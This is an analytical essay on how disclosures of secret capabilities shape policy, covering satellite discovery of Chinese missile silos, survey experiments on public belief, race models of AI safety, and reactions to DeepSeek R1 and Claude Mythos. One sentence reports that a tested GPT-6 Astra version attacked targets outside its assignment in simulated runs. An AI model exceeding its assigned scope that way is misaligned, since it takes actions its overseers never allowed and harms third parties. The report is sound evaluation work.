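Non-government experts do not answer to a minister, but they depend on outside funding. The article announcing the Hami field acknowledges support from four foundations. One of them, the Ploughshares Fund, works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and the article recommends arms control. Anyone with the images could check whether there were domes in the desert, so the funding has no bearing on that finding. It is more relevant to the policy advice and to which countries analysts choose to search.

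Non-government experts also depend on commercial satellite images, which Korda writes can be prohibitively expensive for an individual researcher. Planet supplied the images of Yumen and Hami and publicised both discoveries while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company gained from a dramatic result, although it did not count the silos itself. Free images can partly replace commercial ones. Lee found the Ordos field using only public European images, but their coarser resolution makes it harder to tell a silo from something else.

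Some of this work also has ties to government. Faust wrote his study at Johns Hopkins University, but it appeared on Tearline, a website where the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, an American intelligence agency, publishes outside research. He measured the terrain at the three known fields, then looked elsewhere in China for similar flat, bare ground within 81 kilometres of a railway and with at least 25 metres of soil above the bedrock. He named eight areas where new fields might appear. Chinese planners can also read the study, and so can avoid those areas or use shelters of a different shape.

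There is no clear sign that the published discoveries changed how China built its missile silos. The builders at Ordos used round domes, unlike the rectangular ones at Yumen and Hami, but work at Ordos had started by May 2021, before anyone published the first discovery. The analysts attribute the change to practical construction reasons.

Private experts have no duty to consider the diplomatic effects of what they publish. News of the Hami field came out while Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, was visiting China, and two days before she met Russian officials in Geneva to discuss nuclear arms. A government would probably have considered that timing carefully before publishing. Korda and Kristensen knew about the Geneva meeting, since their article mentioned it. The talks ended without a result, but they were only the first of a planned series, and nobody has shown that the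 silos affected them.

Outside analysts' freedom to publish can be valuable, since they would have had none of Kissinger's reasons for keeping quiet about Israel's bomb in 1969. But they cannot know what a government is trying to arrange in private, and they have almost no way to judge from satellite pictures whether the target will yield or a frightened neighbour will start a similar programme.

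Most of these analysts also lack formal training. Korda, who taught himself, warns that without instruction in ethics and quality control the field could spread reckless or false claims. Faked and altered satellite images increase that risk. His organisation ran its first course for new analysts, which included sessions on ethics, in June 2025, and a second in June 2026 that drew more than 250 applications. The training is voluntary, and anyone with a credit card can buy a satellite image and publish an interpretation of it.

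## Survey experiments on how the public responds

A picture of a weapons site puts public pressure on a government only if people believe it. After a real disclosure, belief is hard to measure because everyone hears the news at about the same time and from several sources. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary one feature of a short scenario. Half the respondents might read that the CIA found a missile site, and the other half that a satellite company did. Random assignment should make the two groups much alike in age, party and trust in government. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other then favour sanctions, the source of the news probably explains most of the gap.

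The drawback of this control is that participants answer questions about an invented crisis after reading a few sentences. In a real crisis, they would also hear the accused state's denials and their own politicians' arguments.

### Private images and a president's word

*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021) starts with a real case in which commercial satellite images contradicted a president's claim. After his 2018 summit with Kim Jong-un, President Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news reports carried commercial satellite images of thirteen hidden missile bases. After a second summit failed in February 2019, new images showed North Korea rebuilding a missile site it had partly taken apart, and even Trump acknowledged that the country's arsenal had grown.

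In the first of two experiments on Americans, satellite images from the CIA, Planet Labs or Brookings confirmed or contradicted a president's warning about a rival's nuclear programme. Respondents then said whether they thought the statement was accurate, whether they would support the president and his statements in future, and whether they backed his policies. In the second, the images revealed something that no government had acknowledged, which the researchers expected to raise support for more assertive policies.

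The commercial images shifted opinion. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos found that, depending on what they showed, the images strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government. A president's official statements therefore have less influence when private evidence contradicts them. Lin-Greenberg says in his lecture slides that private images affect support for the leader and for foreign policies, and public demands for more hawkish action.

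The respondents' ratings of the sources suggest why a company can compete with an intelligence agency.

| Source | Capability (out of 5) | Politicisation (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| US government intelligence | 3.77 | 3.16 |
| Think tank | 3.31 | 2.85 |
| Commercial firm | 3.29 | 2.89 |

Respondents rated the government as more competent than the private sources but also more political. The false claims about Iraqi weapons may be one reason, though the ratings are not enough to confirm it. Respondents did not see the private sources as neutral either, since both scored above the middle of the politicisation scale.

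Lin-Greenberg predicted that private information would move opinion at least as much as the same information from the government. This is harder to establish than that private images have any effect. The first experiment had six combinations of source and message, so an equal split of the 2,067 respondents would put only about 345 in each group. A gap of up to seven percentage points between two groups that size could easily be due to chance, so a company could be somewhat less persuasive than the CIA without the survey detecting it. The sample also had too many veterans, and too few Hispanic respondents and people earning over $75,000. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect could be larger or smaller in the country as a whole.

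Planet Labs has since given the public a reason to question its independence. *Responding to OSINT*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the company began delaying its high-resolution images of the region a week into the 2026 war with Iran. The delay was four days at first and then two weeks, and the restricted area grew to cover all of Iran as well as American and allied bases. The company said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to attack American and allied forces or civilians. The US government later asked it to withhold images of certain areas. Even if a firm can contradict a president in a survey experiment, it may not release the images it would need to do so during a war.

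Leaders may also act on the public reaction they expect. Writing in Good Authority after the discovery of the Chinese silo fields, Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg suggested that Washington might have kept quiet partly to protect sources and methods and partly to avoid pressure at home for a tougher line on Beijing. Their experiments did not test whether expected public pressure influences such decisions. The think tank CNAS (2022) credits commercial images with helping to rally public support for Ukraine. That is plausible, but no comparison group followed the war without seeing the images.

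### How sure the government sounds

Other American experiments vary how certain the intelligence is. Most of them concern cyberattacks, where a government has to persuade people that it knows who was responsible. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people by Shandler, Porter and Jardine. Respondents compared two attacks on the United States, for example one that intelligence sources were 70% sure came from China and one they were 40% sure came from Britain, and chose whether to retaliate and against whom. The means of retaliation and the risk of escalation also varied. Support for retaliation fell as the government's stated certainty fell. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* also identifies certainty as a factor in support for retaliation, along with when the government names the attacker.

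These results give officials who want action a reason to leave out doubts, because an estimate that admits doubt wins less support for action than a confident one. The amount of support probably doesn't carry over to weapons programmes. Earlier surveys cited in *Responding to Uncertainty* found people less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage, and a secret weapons site has not yet done any damage.

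*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* compares endorsements of an accusation by partisan, intelligence and independent non-government sources, and reports that Americans were polarised along party lines, particularly about the threat from Russia. Some of this division may be "cheerleading", in which people give the answer that suits their party without quite believing it. If so, a survey taken after a disclosure would overstate how much the two sides disagree about the facts.

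*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that statements by unnamed officials can raise support for using force because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. That would give governments a reason to use authorised leaks to win domestic support. But the argument concerns secrets about a democracy's own foreign policy, and leaks about a rival's weapons programme may not reassure the public.

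### Accusations against Russia in four countries

A government that wants other countries to join sanctions needs to persuade people in those countries more than it needs to persuade Americans. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, none of which had joined the sanctions against Russia. The experiment concerned accusations of war crimes in Ukraine, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons intelligence, but in both cases a government accuses a rival in front of third states.

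All respondents read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group read only this, while a second also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes. A third group read the same accusation with the International Criminal Court (ICC) as the accuser. Respondents then rated how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes, and said whether their own government should impose sanctions or send aid to Ukraine.

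On average, the American accusation lowered both belief in Russian guilt and support for sanctions. The International Criminal Court's accusation had almost no average effect on belief in guilt. Its effects on support for sanctions and aid were positive but often too small to distinguish from chance.

Chaudoin and Lim explain the backlash with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new information. Let π be the probability of guilt that a person has in mind beforehand, and σ the share of the time she expects the accuser to be right. After hearing the accusation, her probability of guilt should be

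πσ / [πσ + (1 − π)(1 − σ)].

Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the accused state is guilty. If she expects the accuser to be right 70% of the time, the accusation raises her estimate to about 78%. If she expects it to be right 30% of the time, her estimate falls to about 39%, because she takes the accusation as a sign of innocence. If she expects it to be right half the time, her estimate doesn't change. Backlash therefore requires a person to expect the accuser to be wrong more than half the time.

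To test this, Chaudoin and Lim asked respondents beforehand how likely Russia was to have broken the laws of war and how much they trusted each accuser. They then split respondents at their own country's median. The table shows the change in belief in Russian guilt, in points out of 100, compared with similar people who read no accusation.

| Prior belief in guilt | Trust in the accuser | After the ICC's accusation | After the US accusation |
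|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Low | High | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| High | Low | −3.0 | −4.4 |
| High | High | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The ICC results fit the theory well. The theory predicts the most persuasion among people who trust the accuser but doubted Russia's guilt, and the most backlash among people who distrust the accuser but already thought Russia guilty. Neither group's change is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the two changes is. In the first group, the ICC's accusation also raised support for military and other aid by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

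The American results fit less well, because the accusation failed to persuade even people with above-median trust in the United States. The median split may explain this. In Turkey, average trust in the United States was only 36 out of 100, so some people in the "high trust" group may still have thought the country unreliable. Alternatively, reading about the United States may have reminded some respondents that they disliked it, and they sided with Russia without considering how often American claims are right.

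The effects are small, perhaps because many respondents had heard both accusations long before. Reading the US accusation also lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points out of 100, whereas the ICC's accusation raised trust in the court. Chaudoin and Lim warn that each badly received accusation could make the next one less persuasive. They advise governments to speak through international organisations, which is consistent with the earlier evidence about Iran, where an IAEA finding had more influence than Israel's claims. They did not test accusations from a private satellite analyst, so it is unclear whether people in India or Turkey would regard an American company as independent of Washington. They also showed respondents no evidence, and a photograph might persuade people who would dismiss an accusation alone.

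### Whether leaders follow

Public opinion changes diplomacy only if leaders respond to it. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Atomic responsiveness* by surveying 103 members of the British parliament, and 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined being the national security adviser and read an invented intelligence memorandum. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of people in a chemical attack on American or British bases. The memorandum reported a poll in which 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, or one in which 81% opposed it.

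| Sample | Would advise a nuclear strike if the public was opposed | If the public was in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because so few took part. The poll mattered less when the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack, and only the British employees showed a clear effect. Smetana and colleagues compare these figures with earlier experiments on conventional force. Public support made Israeli legislators 16 points more willing to back strikes on Lebanon, British members of parliament 19 points more willing to back patrols in the South China Sea, and American officers 15 points more willing to back operations in Somalia. They also cite a 2025 study in which public opinion affected American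 foreign policy practitioners' preferences on sanctions against Russia.

Officials in democracies do respond to polls, at least in hypothetical scenarios. But the invented polls differ far more than opinion is likely to move after a disclosure. In one, 81% of the public is opposed, and in the other 81% is in favour, so support differs by at least 62 points. If officials responded in proportion, a disclosure that moved public opinion by five points would change the advice of only one or two officials in a hundred. They may not respond in proportion, though, and a small shift could matter more if it turned a minority into a majority.

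None of these experiments tests the whole sequence from a disclosure through public opinion to a leader's decision. Real cases suggest that one step often does not lead to the next. Trump met Kim again in June 2019, after the satellite images had undercut his claims. Among the four countries that Chaudoin and Lim surveyed, support for military aid to Ukraine was strongest in India, but only Turkey's government had sent any. The researchers also asked respondents about sanctions, aid or retaliation, but did not test whether a disclosure makes people more willing to negotiate.

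Public opinion in the enforcing country may influence a target even when the target knows that country's leaders are reluctant to act. In a third scenario, in which Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian troops, 82% of American government employees expected Indian nuclear retaliation when the Indian public favoured it, compared with 61% when the public opposed it. A disclosure that convinces an enforcer's voters could similarly make its threats more believable abroad. But the respondents were American and British, and officials in Beijing or Tehran may read a foreign poll differently.

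The link between public opinion and government policy is weakest in closed political systems, which include several of the states whose programmes others most want to expose. Smetana and colleagues leave open whether outsiders see non-democratic governments as unresponsive to their publics, and they did not survey officials from any such government. Leaders who do not face competitive elections can still fear unrest or nationalist anger. But their citizens first have to hear the news, and in 2021 even some Chinese security experts were unsure whether the new missile silos in their country were silos or windmills.

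## What rivals can learn about frontier AI and what models of races predict

Once the shelters came off, analysts could tell from photographs whether China had built missile silos or windmills. Photographs are much less useful for judging frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can show that a company has built a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a model that could break into military networks.

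### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity. Satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and chip sales leave commercial records. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a project has.

The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of training data may matter as much, and outsiders can't see any of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with far less infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

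Even a model's developer may not know everything it can do. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), explains that newer models can use extra computing power to reason before they answer. Some tasks are possible only with a lot of reasoning, so a test run with little computing power can miss an ability that a user with more would find. The national security leaders interviewed for the paper were deeply uncertain. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said decision-makers heard both that AI would end the human race and that it could not add four-digit numbers.

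| | Secret nuclear programme | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Test sites, reactors, silos | Data centres, power supply, chip purchases |
| Hard to see | Number and design of weapons | Algorithms, ability of unreleased models |
| What the owner publishes | Usually nothing, or a denial | Test scores of its own choosing |
| Clearest proof of ability | A nuclear explosion | A released model that others can test |
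| Main international rule | The NPT | No treaty limiting a model's ability |

The largest difference between frontier AI and secret weapons programmes is that AI companies publish test scores. They want customers and investors to know how good their models are, whereas a government with a secret bomb programme usually wants nobody to know about it. But companies also have reasons to publish their best results and leave out embarrassing ones, so outsiders still want someone independent to check the scores.

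### Who does the checking

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, does work much like that of the analysts who found China's silos. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, first among operating sites at about 946 megawatts.

METR, a non-profit organisation, measures a model's ability by estimating the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

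The official testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the British institute reported on a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it had tested before release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could test without the company's help because DeepSeek lets anyone download them.

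Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth could study the silo field at Yumen without China's permission. METR and the government institutes cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so they are more like IAEA inspectors visiting declared facilities. If a company stopped cooperating, outsiders would still know the size of its data centres but would lose most of their independent evidence about its newest models.

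### A race in which information raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of what AI developers do with information about each other. They concluded that it generally makes the race more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability x, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ.
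2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, x − s, finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, between 0 and 1, stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means differences in capability matter more to the result than cutting corners does.

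Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium for n teams depends on what the teams know. Safety never exceeds 1 in any of the model's formulas.

| What teams know | Equilibrium safety |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | µ / (en) |
| Their own capability | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | The leader chooses its lead over the second team, divided by e |

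Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows anything, each chooses complete safety. Cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but the extra risk of disaster if it won would cancel the gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half its capability. If the rival follows this rule, its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team with capability x and safety s wins with probability x − s. The team's expected payoff is s(x − s), which is largest when s is half of x. Weak teams therefore take large risks, because they know they are unlikely to win otherwise.

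If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level according to the size of its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.2. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. If it chose 0.2, the other team could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain. So the leader chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

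| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |

Making teams' capabilities public reduces the risk when one team is far ahead but greatly increases it when two strong teams are close. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 0% if teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

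When capability matters more, the risk falls whether capabilities are private or public, but it falls proportionally less when they are public. If capabilities are private, the risk is high only when both teams are weak, whereas if they are public, it can be high whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. At µ = 2, the risk is only a quarter higher with public capabilities than with private ones. At µ = 10, it is about seven times as high, at 9.7% compared with about 1.3%.

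Publicity isn't always worse than secrecy in this model. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know each other's. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to such ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is less true today because a company can judge its own prospects using the scaling laws Pruet and colleagues describe, which are measured relationships that show how models improve as developers use more computing power.

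The number of teams also matters. With five teams instead of two, and e = 1 and µ = 2 as before, the risk is 60% when teams have no information about capability and about 67% whether they know only their own or everyone's. In a crowded race where teams already know their own capability, publishing everyone's would therefore add almost nothing to an already high risk.

### What changes when luck matters

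The highest score always wins in the Armstrong model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this assumption and get a different result about publicity. They keep two competitors, now states, and the choice between safety and speed, but they let luck affect who wins. If state 1 leads state 2 by d in net performance, which is capability minus safety, its chance of winning is

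1 / [1 + exp(−md)].

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader wins for certain and the model reduces to Armstrong's.

The effect of luck is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and know it. The equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues imply that each state chooses a safety level of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, the risk of disaster is 90% when m is 20, 67% when it is 6, and zero when it is 2 or less. If luck largely decides the race, reducing safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so neither state reduces it much. In Armstrong's version, the same two states would take no precautions.

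Secrecy is more dangerous relative to public information when luck plays a larger part in who wins. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength may keep cutting corners in the hope that the rival is weak too, and with luck it sometimes wins. If capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners will hardly help. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and riskier above that.

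At the decisive end in this example, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public, so secrecy has no large advantage there. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that a race in which states do not know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.

Their historical examples fit the model less well than they suggest. They argue that the United States raced to build intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed it was behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But on their own figures, most of the build-up came after Washington learned in 1961 that it was ahead, with 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. They also cite South Africa as a case in which secrecy avoided a race, but its test site became public knowledge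 in August 1977, and it is unclear which close rival the country would have raced.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending grew, and the project went ahead with its first test in 1945 even though some scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

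It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is now. Scaling laws suggest that a company with more computing power can count on a better model, which would mean a high m. R1 suggests a lower m, because a company with fewer resources came close to the leaders through better methods. Beliefs also matter, because governments choose how much risk to take based on the race they think they are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid progress being certain could make a race more dangerous, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. More recent forecasts often give much earlier dates. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

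In AI, the losing side can also cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If both sides' precautions matter equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities reduce their safety by up to 45%. A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that a state that is behind will use a risky technology only after catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

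Both race models leave out the decision to disclose. In them, chance or the rules determine what each side knows, nobody can lie, and no new competitor joins after hearing how well the others are doing. A government or company deciding whether to announce a breakthrough has to consider what rivals would learn, whether anyone might lie, and whether the news would attract new competitors.

### Showing a capability or hiding it

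Governments face a similar decision about their own secret weapons. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe the difficulty with capabilities that work only while they stay secret. A rival is deterred only by capabilities it knows about, but if it learns how they work, it may find a way to defeat them. In the 1960s, for instance, the United States kept secret its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviet Union made its submarines much harder to track, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability.

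Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider whether it is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military communications. The programme was hard to replace and fairly easy to counter, so hiding it made sense. By contrast, in 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept this traffic was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures.

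Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that governments in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret military capability if they could develop a replacement and doubt that the rival can respond effectively. Most scholars had assumed that governments have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Governments can also reveal only part of a secret. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false details about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data behind it.

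An AI company does something similar when it publishes a test score but keeps the model and its training methods secret. If the model can find flaws in software, how much a disclosure helps a rival might depend on whether it identifies particular flaws. The rival can repair any flaws the company reveals. If the company reveals only that the model is good at finding flaws, the rival knows it should improve its defences but not where to start, and the company can keep using the model to find new ones.

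But competitors can also learn from a score that a problem has a solution, which may be reason enough to spend money looking for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a demonstration of this kind could increase competition. In September 2024 OpenAI presented a model that did better on hard problems when it reasoned for longer, but kept the full reasoning hidden. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which also reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek had published related research before OpenAI's announcement, so the timing doesn't show how much the demonstration helped. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that military capabilities spread in this way.

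### Visible projects and threats of sabotage

Letting rivals see an AI project may also give them a reason to attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. A government that expects sabotage, by cyberattack or even missiles, might decide against the bid.

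This requires rivals to recognise such a bid in time, and the signs they can see are ambiguous. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Such mistakes could be common. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 large computing projects are dangerous, and that an intelligence agency raises the alarm over 80% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the harmless ones. It would raise 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so only about 17% of its alarms would be right.

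Intelligence on a rival's AI work could also miss a real advance. A breakthrough in algorithms might happen too quickly for anyone to respond, and at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, often at several sites. Spying on a rival to gauge its progress may also give the spying country what it needs to catch up. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that AI has no clear red lines and that governments may find it hard to prove who carried out an attack. A threat of sabotage would therefore deter less reliably than a nuclear threat.

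Fuller disclosure might reduce mistakes, but it would also make a genuine lead easier to identify and attack. Kreps and colleagues disagree about how far openness helps. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals have, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks fast competition is itself the danger, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Karl Mueller lists hiding facilities among the ways to discourage an attack, alongside threats of retaliation and reassurance through openness. But a government that hides its data centres to protect them also makes its intentions harder to read.

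Another contributor, James Fearon, doubts that advanced AI would let any country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a rival's lead is a less urgent threat and there is less reason for sabotage. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so an exaggerated claim about an AI model could provoke an attack that an accurate one would not.

Data centres have already come under attack during Iran's war with Israel and the United States, though not to stop a rival developing AI. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks show that such buildings are easy to find and hit, but not that governments will attack a rival to stop its AI development. Brookings'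 *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of frontier AI infrastructure as a strategic choice as well as a commercial one.

### How far the nuclear mechanisms apply

The threat mechanism, in which states arm because disclosure shows them a danger, fits AI fairly well. A government that learns of a rival's advanced model may fear cyberattacks or the weapons that the model could help develop. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on submarine detection ten times faster by 2030, so that submarines now on order could become vulnerable long before they are due to retire.

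But the threat mechanism is harder to identify in AI than in nuclear programmes. A country may build data centres after a rival's breakthrough just because it wants the profits, whereas it would have few commercial reasons to start building a bomb after its neighbour did. Many third states also cannot respond by building a frontier model, because they lack the chips, money or engineers. They are more likely to buy access from a leading company or offer land and power for its data centres.

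The pessimism mechanism fits less well, because no treaty limits how capable a frontier model may be. A country that exceeds its rivals' expectations has broken no international promise, so its success doesn't show that a rule is weak. The closest equivalent to a treaty is the promises companies have made to test their models or hold back dangerous ones. If one company turned out to have skipped its tests, others might take their own promises less seriously. These promises are newer and weaker than the NPT, which may make them easier to undermine. The sociology behind the mechanism suggests that news of violations does most harm to young rules.

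In race models, publicity can make a project more dangerous by revealing to a company that a competitor is close behind. The company may shorten its safety tests to stay ahead, even if no one has broken a rule and it does not consider the competitor a threat to anyone's security.

Companies also complicate the enforcer's role. In the nuclear cases, Washington usually preferred that nobody else acquire the bomb. Many of the leading AI developers are American, so Washington has the most leverage over them but also gains from their success. It can regulate them by law, as it could not regulate India or Brazil, but it may not want to slow them down while Chinese companies are close behind. To restrain Chinese companies, it would have to rely on pressure such as export controls on chips, and there is no agreed limit to enforce.

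Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, attribute much of the difficulty to the technology. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking compliance with a limit would require access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. An inspector or private analyst could then compare what a company was building with an agreed standard. Nobody can currently make that comparison from a photograph of a data centre.

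## How states and companies reacted to revelations about AI in 2025 and 2026

There is no agreed standard to compare AI projects against, so governments and companies have had to react to whatever developers release or admit. Unlike a picture of a missile silo, a released AI model is both evidence and a product that competitors can copy and customers can switch to. As a result, it is often unclear whether Washington is responding to what a strong Chinese model shows about China's AI capabilities or to the product itself.

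### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models despite American limits on chip exports.

Much of this information was public well before investors reacted. The widely quoted training cost of under $6 million came from a December 2024 paper on V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, and covered only the final training run. Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or about $589 billion, on 27 January. By then investors had had a month to read about the cost and a week to read about R1, and DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The app's popularity seems to have made them take the information seriously.

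President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a wake-up call. He had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 only gave his administration a new argument for doing so.

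Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised R1 and said his company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but had said in December that it would arrive around then. In early February Alphabet and Amazon announced much higher spending for 2025, mostly on data centres. Companies usually plan such projects well ahead, and Meta had announced a similar increase three days before Nvidia's shares fell. R1 clearly did not persuade these companies to cut spending, but their announcements do not show that it caused the increases.

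People drew opposite conclusions from R1 about export controls on chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that it made the controls more important. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. R1 does not seem to have settled the argument, since the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, relented in July, and later licensed the more powerful H200.

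Some governments reacted only to the product. Within about two weeks, Texas and Australia had banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, mainly because they feared that the Chinese government would get users' data. The same concern could apply to a much weaker model.

### Mythos, a model few people could use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software. The UK AI Security Institute published its own tests that month, so outsiders did not have to rely only on Anthropic's claims. Most rivals could learn what Mythos did but could not use it, so of the four episodes this one best shows how people react to information alone.

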